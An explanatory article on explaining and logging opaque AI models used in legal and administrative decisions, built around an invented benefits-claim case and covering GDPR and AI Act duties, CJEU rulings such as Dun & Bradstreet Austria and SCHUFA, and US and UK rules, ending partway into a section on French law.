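# Explaining and logging opaque AI models used in legal decisions

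## What an opaque model is and what a court may want to know about it

An opaque model is a computer model whose path from input to output no person can follow, even with full access to its code and its parameters, the numbers set during training. Public authorities already use such models on people's cases. Lord Sales, who sits on the UK Supreme Court, gives British examples in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025). The Home Office has used a tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications, and the Department for Work and Pensions used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, a welfare payment, to investigate. The lecture also cites an official survey from 2024 in which 70% of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it. Courts also encounter opaque models when a party offers a model's output as evidence.

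Opacity causes legal problems because judges expect a public body to act on relevant grounds, and often to state them, and expect anyone who offers evidence to show that it is sound. Where nobody can follow the model, explanations of why it produced an output may help, as may records of what it received, what it returned and what people did next.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout. A benefits authority runs every claim through an opaque scoring model. The model learned from past claims and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the risk that the authority is overpaying. It takes three inputs: the mismatch between the income a claimant declared and the income in other official records, how many reports she sent in late, and how many times she changed address. One claimant scores 0.73. The authority's threshold is 0.70, so her file goes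 to a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots. The language model summarises the file and recommends stopping payment. An official reads the summary and agrees. The payments stop, and she appeals.

If she asks for "the explanation", she may mean why the score came out at 0.73, why the language model recommended stopping payment, or why the official agreed. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The threshold of 0.70 needs a separate explanation, which whoever chose it at the authority should be able to give.

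### Secrecy, lack of training and structure

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people fail to understand an algorithm. Its owner, a company or a state, may keep it secret, the reader may lack the training to read code, or a machine-learned model may have a structure that no reader can understand. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that Burrell separated these reasons because different forms of opacity need different remedies. Sales brings the same distinction into public law and adds that the three can occur together. All three might well occur in the claimant's case. The supplier may call the scoring model a trade secret, she could probably not read it if she had it, and a statistician who read it for her might still be unable to say why it returned 0.73.

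A model that is merely secret can be understood once its owner discloses it. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. According to its documentation, as described in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), the company collects 137 variables by questionnaire, condenses them into subscales, multiplies the subscales and two age variables by fixed weights and adds up the results. Anyone with the weights and the subscale rules could repeat that calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, therefore classes COMPAS as a model that people could read if its owner released it. The documentation may not match the software, however. Rudin also thinks that the real scores do not follow a linear formula, and outsiders cannot settle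 the point while the model stays secret. If the documentation is accurate, COMPAS is secret but not opaque in the sense used here. A court that confuses the two gives the vendor an excuse, because it treats the secrecy as a mathematical limit when an order to disclose would remove it.

Experts can explain a model to people who lack the training to understand it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better education in computing and independent experts who advise the people affected. Sales expects that courts will have to admit more expert evidence, and perhaps allow cross-examination of experts, which English judges rarely do when they review official decisions. He says this will be slow and expensive. A claimant who has just lost her benefits would struggle to pay for it.

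To see why neither remedy reaches structure, compare two models that are both fully public. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) contains a points table for the chance that police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. A learning algorithm chose the lines and the points from data, but the result looks like something a probation officer might have drawn up by hand:

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
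|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Age 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Age 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total *s* runs from −1 to 4, and a second line converts each total into a risk: 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. These figures fit the formula 1/(1 + e^(1−s)). A man of 22 with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having two or more arrests, one for the ordinance arrest and one for his age. His total is 3 points, which gives a risk of 88.1%. His lawyer can correct an error in the record and recalculate the risk by hand during the hearing. If the ordinance arrest belongs to another man of the same name, removing it leaves two arrests, 2 points and a risk of 73.1%.

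Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years. Moonshot publishes the parameters of its best models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes how the company put those of a later version on a public website. A court that ordered Moonshot to hand them over would get a file that anybody can already download.

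A bigger obstacle than time is that a neural network's parameters cannot be understood individually. Each number in the points table has its own meaning, so a reader can take the lines one by one. In a neural network such as Kimi K3, a parameter is typically a multiplier on a connection between two small calculating units. Each unit adds up its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. A parameter's contribution depends on what a great many others have already done to that particular input, and no single line shows the effect of, say, late reports. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that training produces part of the program, so there may be nobody who knows which elements came from the designers and which from patterns in the data. Even the designers, who have both access and training,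 are in this position. According to an international expert report on AI safety quoted by Computer Weekly, the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict "even for developers".

Disclosing such a model is still useful because an expert who has the file can run it on inputs she chooses and examine the outputs. This shows her how the model behaves, but not how it reaches those outputs. For the structural problem itself, *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends choosing a more readable model and accepts that this might reduce accuracy, though Rudin disputes that it would.

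### Interpretable models, explanations and logs

An interpretable model, such as the points table, is simple enough that a person can trace how it reached each output. Rudin describes a spectrum of interpretability instead of giving a single definition for all fields. It runs from models whose variables a reader can take in together to models under only light constraints, such as a rule that the score must rise whenever a certain input rises. For ordinary tabular data, she treats a small number of terms as a useful measure, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A model with few inputs can still be opaque. The claimant's scoring model is opaque because of how it combines its three inputs, though it is much easier to test than a model with three hundred. A vendor's claim that a model is interpretable is not sufficient evidence that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020)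 point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers had treated the attention mechanism, a component of language-processing networks, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

A model that is not interpretable needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. Explanations also differ in scope, as *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a bank loan. A local explanation concerns one decision, for example that the bank refused this loan because of the applicant's low income. A global explanation concerns the model's decisions in general, for example that every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan. For the claimant, "the income mismatch pushed your score over 0.70" would be local, and "each change of address raises the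 score" would be global. A small decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, provides a global explanation because it is short enough to read, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes. Post-hoc explanations are typically local.

For a court, the most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes reflects the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Without any explanation, the judge would at least know that she had not been told how the model reached its prediction.

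An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to its computation. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the American data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would misdescribe how the first model computes them.

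Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short of the full model leaves something out. They want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, if a faithful explanation attributes the claimant's score to the income mismatch, a reader should be better able to predict the model's score for a similar claimant with no mismatch. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. They use several indirect measures, whose results vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

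Lawyers may object that human decisions do not meet this standard either. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) distinguishes the factors that moved a decision-maker from the reasons he later presents. It takes this distinction from legal realism, a school that studies what judges do as well as what they write. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the related complaint that this is a double standard, since people also fall short when they explain themselves. Fresz and colleagues reply that the law does not require equal treatment of humans and machines, and that it may as well demand better explanations where engineers can provide them. This reply is stronger when a vendor could have built a points table than when nobody knows how to produce a reliably faithful explanation of the model.

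An audit log automatically records what a system received, did and returned, and what people then did with the output, but it contains no reasons. The log in the claimant's case could show the three inputs, the score, the model version, the text of the recommendation and how long the official spent on it (perhaps four seconds), but not why the score was 0.73. It could also show that the income figure came from another person's file, and she might then win without anyone explaining the model.

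### Part of the decision, or evidence of a fact

Models have two roles in legal proceedings. A model may help decide a person's case, as both models did when the authority stopped the claimant's payments. A party may also offer a model's output in court to prove a fact, as when a prosecutor relies on a face-recognition match to show who was at the scene.

The two roles raise different questions. When a tribunal reviews a decision, it wants to know, among other things, whether the authority relied on proper considerations. A model that is rarely wrong can still rely on improper ones. Frequent moves might predict overpayment well, for example, and a judge might still hold that moving house is no ground for stopping someone's benefits. When a party offers the output as evidence, the tribunal needs to know how strongly it supports the alleged fact, and error rates matter more than reasons. If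 the authority tells the tribunal that a score of 0.73 proves that the claimant concealed income, even a fully accurate explanation of how the model produced the score would not establish that. The tribunal would need to know how often claimants with such scores turn out to have concealed nothing. The same score can play both roles in one hearing, and the authority may switch between them without saying so.

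### What each reader needs

The claimant needs a local explanation in ordinary language. She needs to know which inputs counted against her, so that she can check them, and what would have changed the result. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) summarizes this as a need for explanations that are comprehensible and contestable. Fresz and colleagues doubt that any single type of explanation can meet all these needs and suggest giving people several types together.

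The official needs help earlier, before he agrees. Fresz and colleagues borrow a standard for his task from German company law, under which a director who relies on an outside expert must check the advice for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions that a layperson could spot. The official would check the language model's summary for the same problems and compare it with the file. He also needs an indication of the scoring model's confidence in this case, because the score of 0.73 is close to the threshold. He should keep a copy of whatever he relied on.

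A judge is more concerned with how the authority used the model than with its arithmetic. Sales suggests that courts examine whether the official considered four things: whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the decision's purpose, how accurately the system performs in live use, how much weight to give facts outside the model, and how uncertain the causal connection is between the inputs and the prediction. Facts outside the model could decide the claimant's appeal. If she reported late because she was in hospital, none of the three inputs would show it.

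A finished explanation is of little use to the opposing expert, because her job is to find out whether it is true. She wants the model or a way to run it, the results of earlier tests, and the documents engineers wrote while building the model. Sales expects design documents and training manuals to become more important as evidence, and he warns that claimants will have to collect this material and brief experts within the short time limits of judicial review.

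A regulator looks at the whole model and at many decisions, while the claimant has only one file. According to Sales, bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has produced enough decisions for patterns to appear. A regulator with the logs of ten thousand claims could check whether people who leave temporary housing score high merely because they have had to move so often.

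## Finding out which explanation the law requires

The explanation a person can demand depends on who made the decision, how much of it was automated, how it affected them, and which body of law covers decisions of that kind. A lawyer for the claimant whose benefits stopped would establish the first three before consulting any statutes, because they determine which ones apply.

The supplier of the scoring model, the authority and the official were all involved in the claimant's case. EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), puts the duty to explain on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the personal data. A supplier that only runs the model on the authority's instructions is not a controller, so the authority cannot send the claimant to the supplier for an explanation. The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which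 supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. An authority that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

The lawyer has to look at what the official did to find out how far the decision was automated. A working party of Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a decision still counts as automated if a person routinely applies a machine's output without any influence on the result. So the lawyer would ask whether the official had the power to disagree, what he read besides the summary, and how often he and his colleagues depart from the recommendation.

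The effect on the claimant is easy to establish here. Both the GDPR and the AI Act require a legal or similarly significant effect, and losing a benefit is a legal effect. If the authority had only selected her file for closer review and left her payments unchanged, she would have a much harder argument.

The lawyer should start with the ordinary administrative duty to give reasons, where national law has one, because it applies however the authority reached its decision. British social security regulations, for instance, let claimants ask for a written statement of reasons. The lawyer should then check the GDPR, although police and prosecutors investigating crime work under a separate EU directive. When a party merely offers a model's output in court to prove a fact, the rules of evidence apply instead of these duties.

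### The refused phone contract

The leading authority on what the GDPR requires is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not be trusted to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this information how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency still disclosed nothing more, and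 the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so because it thought the agency had met its obligations. CK then took the case to the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included, at minimum: the personal data that went into the factors, such as date of birth, address and sex; the mathematical formula behind the score; the value CK received on each factor; and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

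According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court suspected that the agency's account was untrue and asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

### What the Court of Justice held

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars had argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held that it does, and that the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The judges noted that some language versions of the regulation stress that the information should be useful and others that it should be important or intelligible, and decided that it must be all three. They also reasoned that people need to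 understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR right to contest it.

The controller therefore has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The words "actually applied" matter most for opaque models, because they come close to requiring an explanation that is faithful, not merely plausible.

Handing over a complex formula does not meet the duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because the person would not understand either. The court's expert had drawn up a list that centred on the formula and the individual values, but the Court of Justice did not adopt it as the standard. A formula may still be owed. The judges objected to the *mere* communication of one as a substitute for an explanation, and an expert acting for the claimant would still want it.

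The complexity of the processing does not release the controller from the duty either, so an authority cannot reply that nobody understands its neural network. However, the Austrian expert's list assumes a formula with separate factors and a value for each, so the agency's model was probably secret rather than opaque, and the agency could have explained it. An authority with an opaque model must still explain the principles actually applied, but it may have no reliable way to find them out. The judgment contains no solution to this problem.

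The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. If one fewer late report would have brought the claimant's score below 0.70, the authority could tell her so without publishing its model. But the Court also requires that she be able to see which of her data the authority used, and an explanation that mentions only late reports would leave out the income mismatch and the changes of address. It would also explain only the score, not why the language model recommended stopping payment.

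The judgment is more cautious about whether CK could verify the explanation herself. She can check that the underlying data are correct because the opening words of Article 15(1) give her access to them. The agency must also explain why the profile used for the operator differed from the result it sent her. The Court did not hold that an explanation has to contain everything needed to prove it true. A claimant can therefore demand a true account, but will often need a court's help to find out whether she has received one.

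If a controller believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the court or the supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever a business secret was at stake, because courts must weigh the interests case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. The supplier of the claimant's scoring model may well have a secret worth protecting, but the court or the supervisory authority must decide how far to protect it.

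### When a score is itself a decision

The phone operator refused CK the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet still owed the explanation because of an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding*, from December 2023. In that case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

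The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also worried that consumers would get no explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not owe one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

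The authority will argue that the claimant's score only sorted the files and that a person took the decision. Her lawyer will answer that each step relied on the one before. The dispute could be settled by finding out how many of the files that scored above 0.70 ended with stopped payments, and how often an official rejected the recommendation. Her case resembles *SCHUFA* quite closely if officials almost never reject a recommendation and spend a few seconds on each file, but not if they reject a third of the recommendations after reading the whole file. *SCHUFA* also concerned a score passed between two companies, so where the authority runs the whole process, the more natural argument is that its own decision was automated throughout.

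A public authority also relies on a different part of Article 22 than a lender does. The article prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a contract requires them, a statute authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Benefits authorities will normally rely on a statute. Under the wording of Article 22(3), the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision apply to decisions based on a contract or consent, while an authorising statute must contain its own suitable safeguards. The claimant has the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) on any of the three grounds, subject to any lawful restriction in national legislation.

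In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are permitted, and letting companies rely on the contract ground even where a human could have taken the decision. The change to the contract ground would matter little to a benefits authority. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. Those amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), change the AI Act and the laws on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR. Unless the proposal becomes law, the wording that the Court interpreted in CK's case will continue to apply.

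### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Two articles of the AI Act deal with explanation, and they protect different people. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may go wrong, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and any technical means it has of explaining its output. The benefits authority is entitled to this information, but the claimant is not. Article 13 still helps her indirectly, because an authority that received proper instructions cannot easily claim it didn't know what they said, and her lawyer can ask for them.

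Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and national or EU law may make other exceptions.

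Article 86 is useful because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. If the authority proves that its official read the file and made up his own mind, the claimant may lose her right to an explanation under the GDPR, but she can usually still get one under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere, so the two provisions fit together fairly well. The explanations they require differ somewhat. Under Article 86, an account of the system's "role" could be as thin as "the score selected your file for review", whereas the GDPR requires an explanation of the principles by which the score was produced.

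### Which systems are high-risk

Both articles depend on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas, with specific uses under each. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer the most detailed reading so far. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July, and has until August 2027 to publish the final version. Anyone citing the draft should first check whether a final text has replaced it, and should identify it as a draft.

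The draft leaves little doubt about how benefits systems are classified. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In one of the European Commission's examples, which is close to the claimant's case, a system flags benefit applications that show signs of irregularity or fraud, and a human case handler takes over. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because the flag determines whether an application faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. An authority cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human, because the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

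Systems that do only minor work, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, can be exempt. The authority might claim this exemption for the language model, arguing that it only summarised a file. But the draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler only if the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. The official in the claimant's case read only the summary, and the language model also recommended an outcome. The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring a claimant's risk is profiling. The authority cannot argue about the two models separately, because the European Commission wants to classify systems that jointly influence a decision as one system.

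Courts have their own entry in Annex III. It covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. Although the entry joins these activities with "and", the Commission reads them as alternatives, so help with either is enough. A tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, as is one that analyses the facts of a case and suggests precedents. A keyword search engine is not high-risk. Nor is software that transcribes a hearing, even if its errors end up in the record, but software that also picks out the key arguments from the transcript might be. Some tools are covered by the entry but qualify for the exemption for minor tasks, such as one that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points she may have missed without suggesting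 how to resolve them.

The entry does not cover systems that the parties and their lawyers use. A court-appointed expert may count as acting on the court's behalf, but one hired by a party does not. So if the benefits authority's lawyers feed the claimant's file to a model and submit the result to the tribunal, this entry does not entitle her to an explanation of it. If the tribunal itself used a model to match her facts to earlier cases and based its decision on the output, Article 86 would on its face let her ask the tribunal what role the model played. That assumes the tribunal counts as a judicial authority, which under the draft depends on matters such as its independence and its power to give binding decisions.

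### The new dates, and whether Article 86 moved

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards setting out how providers could comply were not ready by then. Even in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one had appeared, on quality management. The European Parliament and Council therefore postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The postponement includes Article 13 and the duty in Article 12 to build systems that keep logs.

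The postponement does not affect Article 86, because it covers only those three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 113, under which everything without a special date applies from 2 August 2026. On that wording, the right to an explanation is already in force.

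It is much less clear whether the claimant can use Article 86 yet. A deployer could argue that no system is high-risk in law until December 2027, because Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A decent reply is that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that list exists. The legislators also attributed the delay to missing standards and missing national authorities, which have little to do with whether a deployer can tell someone how it reached a decision. But the recitals to the amending regulation do not mention Article 86, so neither side can point to a stated intention.

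The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It says that "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Deployers are operators, and the rule is not confined to Chapter III, so read literally it also exempts an authority's existing system from Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the rule as covering the high-risk obligations, and on that narrower reading Article 86 might still apply to existing systems. The literal reading seems stronger. A lawyer advising the claimant in late 2026 would rely on the GDPR and national administrative law, and plead Article 86 as a second ground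 without expecting much from it.

The postponement also affects the duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them. That duty is in Article 26, which is in Section 3, so deployers don't have to comply until December 2027. Even if Article 86 applies today, a person may not know that a high-risk system was involved and that they could ask about it.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

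The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. Its most precise rule concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. The lender cannot say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards, so "Your score was above 0.70" would not be an adequate reason.

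Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing an applicant based on a score must be factors it actually scored. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose those applicants average 20 points for length of employment and 15 for existing debt, and a refused applicant got 5 and 13. She fell short by 15 points on employment and 2 on debt, so employment is the principal reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. This is considerably less than the explanation of procedure and principles that CK was entitled to.

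The method assumes that each factor has its own points. An opaque model has none, so the lender needs another way to divide the score among the inputs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute, the regulation and its commentary remained, and none of them has an exception for models that are hard to explain.

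Benefits are not credit, so ECOA would not help the claimant. If she lived in the United States, she would rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing and adequate notice of its reasons before it ends their payments. The agency has this duty whether or not a computer was involved. The Court later required less for disability benefits, so the process a claimant is owed depends on the kind of benefit.

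Colorado has tried to legislate more broadly. Its 2024 AI statute, SB 24-205, originally required a deployer that used a high-risk system in an adverse decision to disclose the principal reasons for the decision, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the type and sources of the data it processed. The deployer also had to give the person a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature delayed that act to June 2026 and then passed SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027. Many published summaries of "the Colorado AI Act" still describe the 2024 version, so a lawyer there should check SB 26-189 for which decisions are covered and what the notice must contain.

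### Automated decisions in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since February 2026. Solely automated decisions with significant effects used to be banned apart from a few exceptions, and most are now permitted if the controller offers safeguards. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain where the decision draws on sensitive data such as health records, which could matter to the claimant if the file that the language model summarised mentions a stay in hospital.

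The safeguards apply when a decision is taken without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. An official's agreement with a summary after a few seconds is poor evidence of meaningful involvement, though the Act sets no minimum. The UK version of Article 15 still gives people a right of access to meaningful information about the logic involved. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind British courts, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit, but they may take it into account when they interpret the UK wording, which is still much the same as the EU's.

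### The duties applied to the claimant

The table sets out what each duty would mean for the claimant if her authority were in the place concerned.

| Duty | Who owes it | What the explanation must contain | In the claimant's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| National administrative law | The authority | Reasons for the decision, to the standard of that country | Her first resort where such a duty exists; it does not matter how automated the decision was |
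| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, here the authority | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in plain and concise form | Applies if the official had no real influence; should cover the three inputs, how they led to 0.73 and what the language model contributed |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the authority | Instructions for interpreting the output, with accuracy and known limits | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for an unchanged existing system; she cannot invoke it herself |
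| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, here the authority | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Useful if the official really decided; formally in force since 2 August 2026, but doubtful for a system already in service |
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The lender | The specific principal reasons, taken from factors actually scored | Does not apply, since a benefit is not credit |
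| Due process (US) | The state agency | Notice of the reasons; for welfare payments, a hearing before they end | Applies whether or not the agency used a model |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | To be taken from the 2026 text | To be taken from the 2026 text | No help before January 2027; she must check that it covers benefits |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The controller, here the authority | Information about the decision, with a chance to respond, reach a human and contest it | Applies if the official's involvement was not meaningful |

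## Choosing between an opaque and an interpretable model

The benefits authority must explain to the claimant the principles it applied, whichever model it uses. The choice of model largely determines how hard this is. Before comparing models for accuracy, the authority should check whether the law allows opaque models for the task. Courts in Luxembourg, Paris and Wisconsin have set different limits on their use.

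### Self-learning systems and air passengers

The European ruling that goes furthest is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022), which concerns air travel. Under an EU directive, airlines send police units the record of each booking, including the itinerary, seat and means of payment. Software compares these records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are supposed to pick out terrorists and serious criminals not yet known to the police. A Belgian human rights group asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the national law behind the scheme, and that court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice let the directive stand but read many limits into it.

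One of those judges later explained in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024) that criteria are not pre-determined if a machine-learning system can change them or their weights without a human intervening or reviewing the change. The judges added that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. That could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. This remedy matters because five out of six people whom the automated screening identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrongly matched.

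Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The campaign group Access Now reads it as prohibiting self-learning systems for profiling passengers. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, thinks this reading goes too far. He reads the Court as excluding only systems that rewrite their own criteria without human involvement or that are too opaque for a court to review, so the police could still use a system that humans supervise and that gives satisfactory reasons. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, replies that such a system would be hard to find, and calls the ruling a de facto ban. Fixing a model's inputs in advance does not fix the rules it learns from them, and an official who reviews a match cannot do much if nobody knows what caused it. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), finds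 the passage ambiguous. She suspects the Court would accept machine learning under very strict conditions, and warns that officials who draw up profiles themselves also stereotype people.

The main question for a benefits authority is whether this applies outside air travel. The rule against self-learning systems depends on the word "pre-determined", which appears in the passenger directive but not in the law on benefits. The point about remedies rests on the Charter, so Daniel Mügge argues in *Squaring the triangle of fundamental rights concerns* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that it could restrict unexplainable AI much more widely. The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, so a claimant's lawyer would have to tie the argument to the GDPR or another EU rule.

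The opacity argument also seems to reflect the Court's concern better. A learning algorithm produced the points table for released prisoners, yet any lawyer can check the table. A ban on all machine-learned models would cover that table but allow a hand-written formula with a thousand terms, which is harder to check. The objection to opacity applies to the claimant's scoring model, but the objection to self-revision does not, because the model, like most scoring models, stayed fixed after it was trained on past cases.

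Her lawyer could also use an older case that Biltgen describes, which did not involve machine learning. Spain had refused entry to two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database. The alerts contained no reasons, and the Court held in 2006 that Spain could not refuse entry because of the alerts alone. An official who stops payments because a file scored 0.73 relies on much the same kind of alert. However, the 2006 ruling depended on special protections for the families of EU citizens.

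### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

The French Constitutional Council's decision 2018-765 DC, four years before the passenger case, concerned public authorities in general. Parliament had allowed them to make decisions about individuals using only an algorithm. The challengers objected that a self-learning algorithm would eventually produce its own rules, and that the authority would then not know which rules it was applying.

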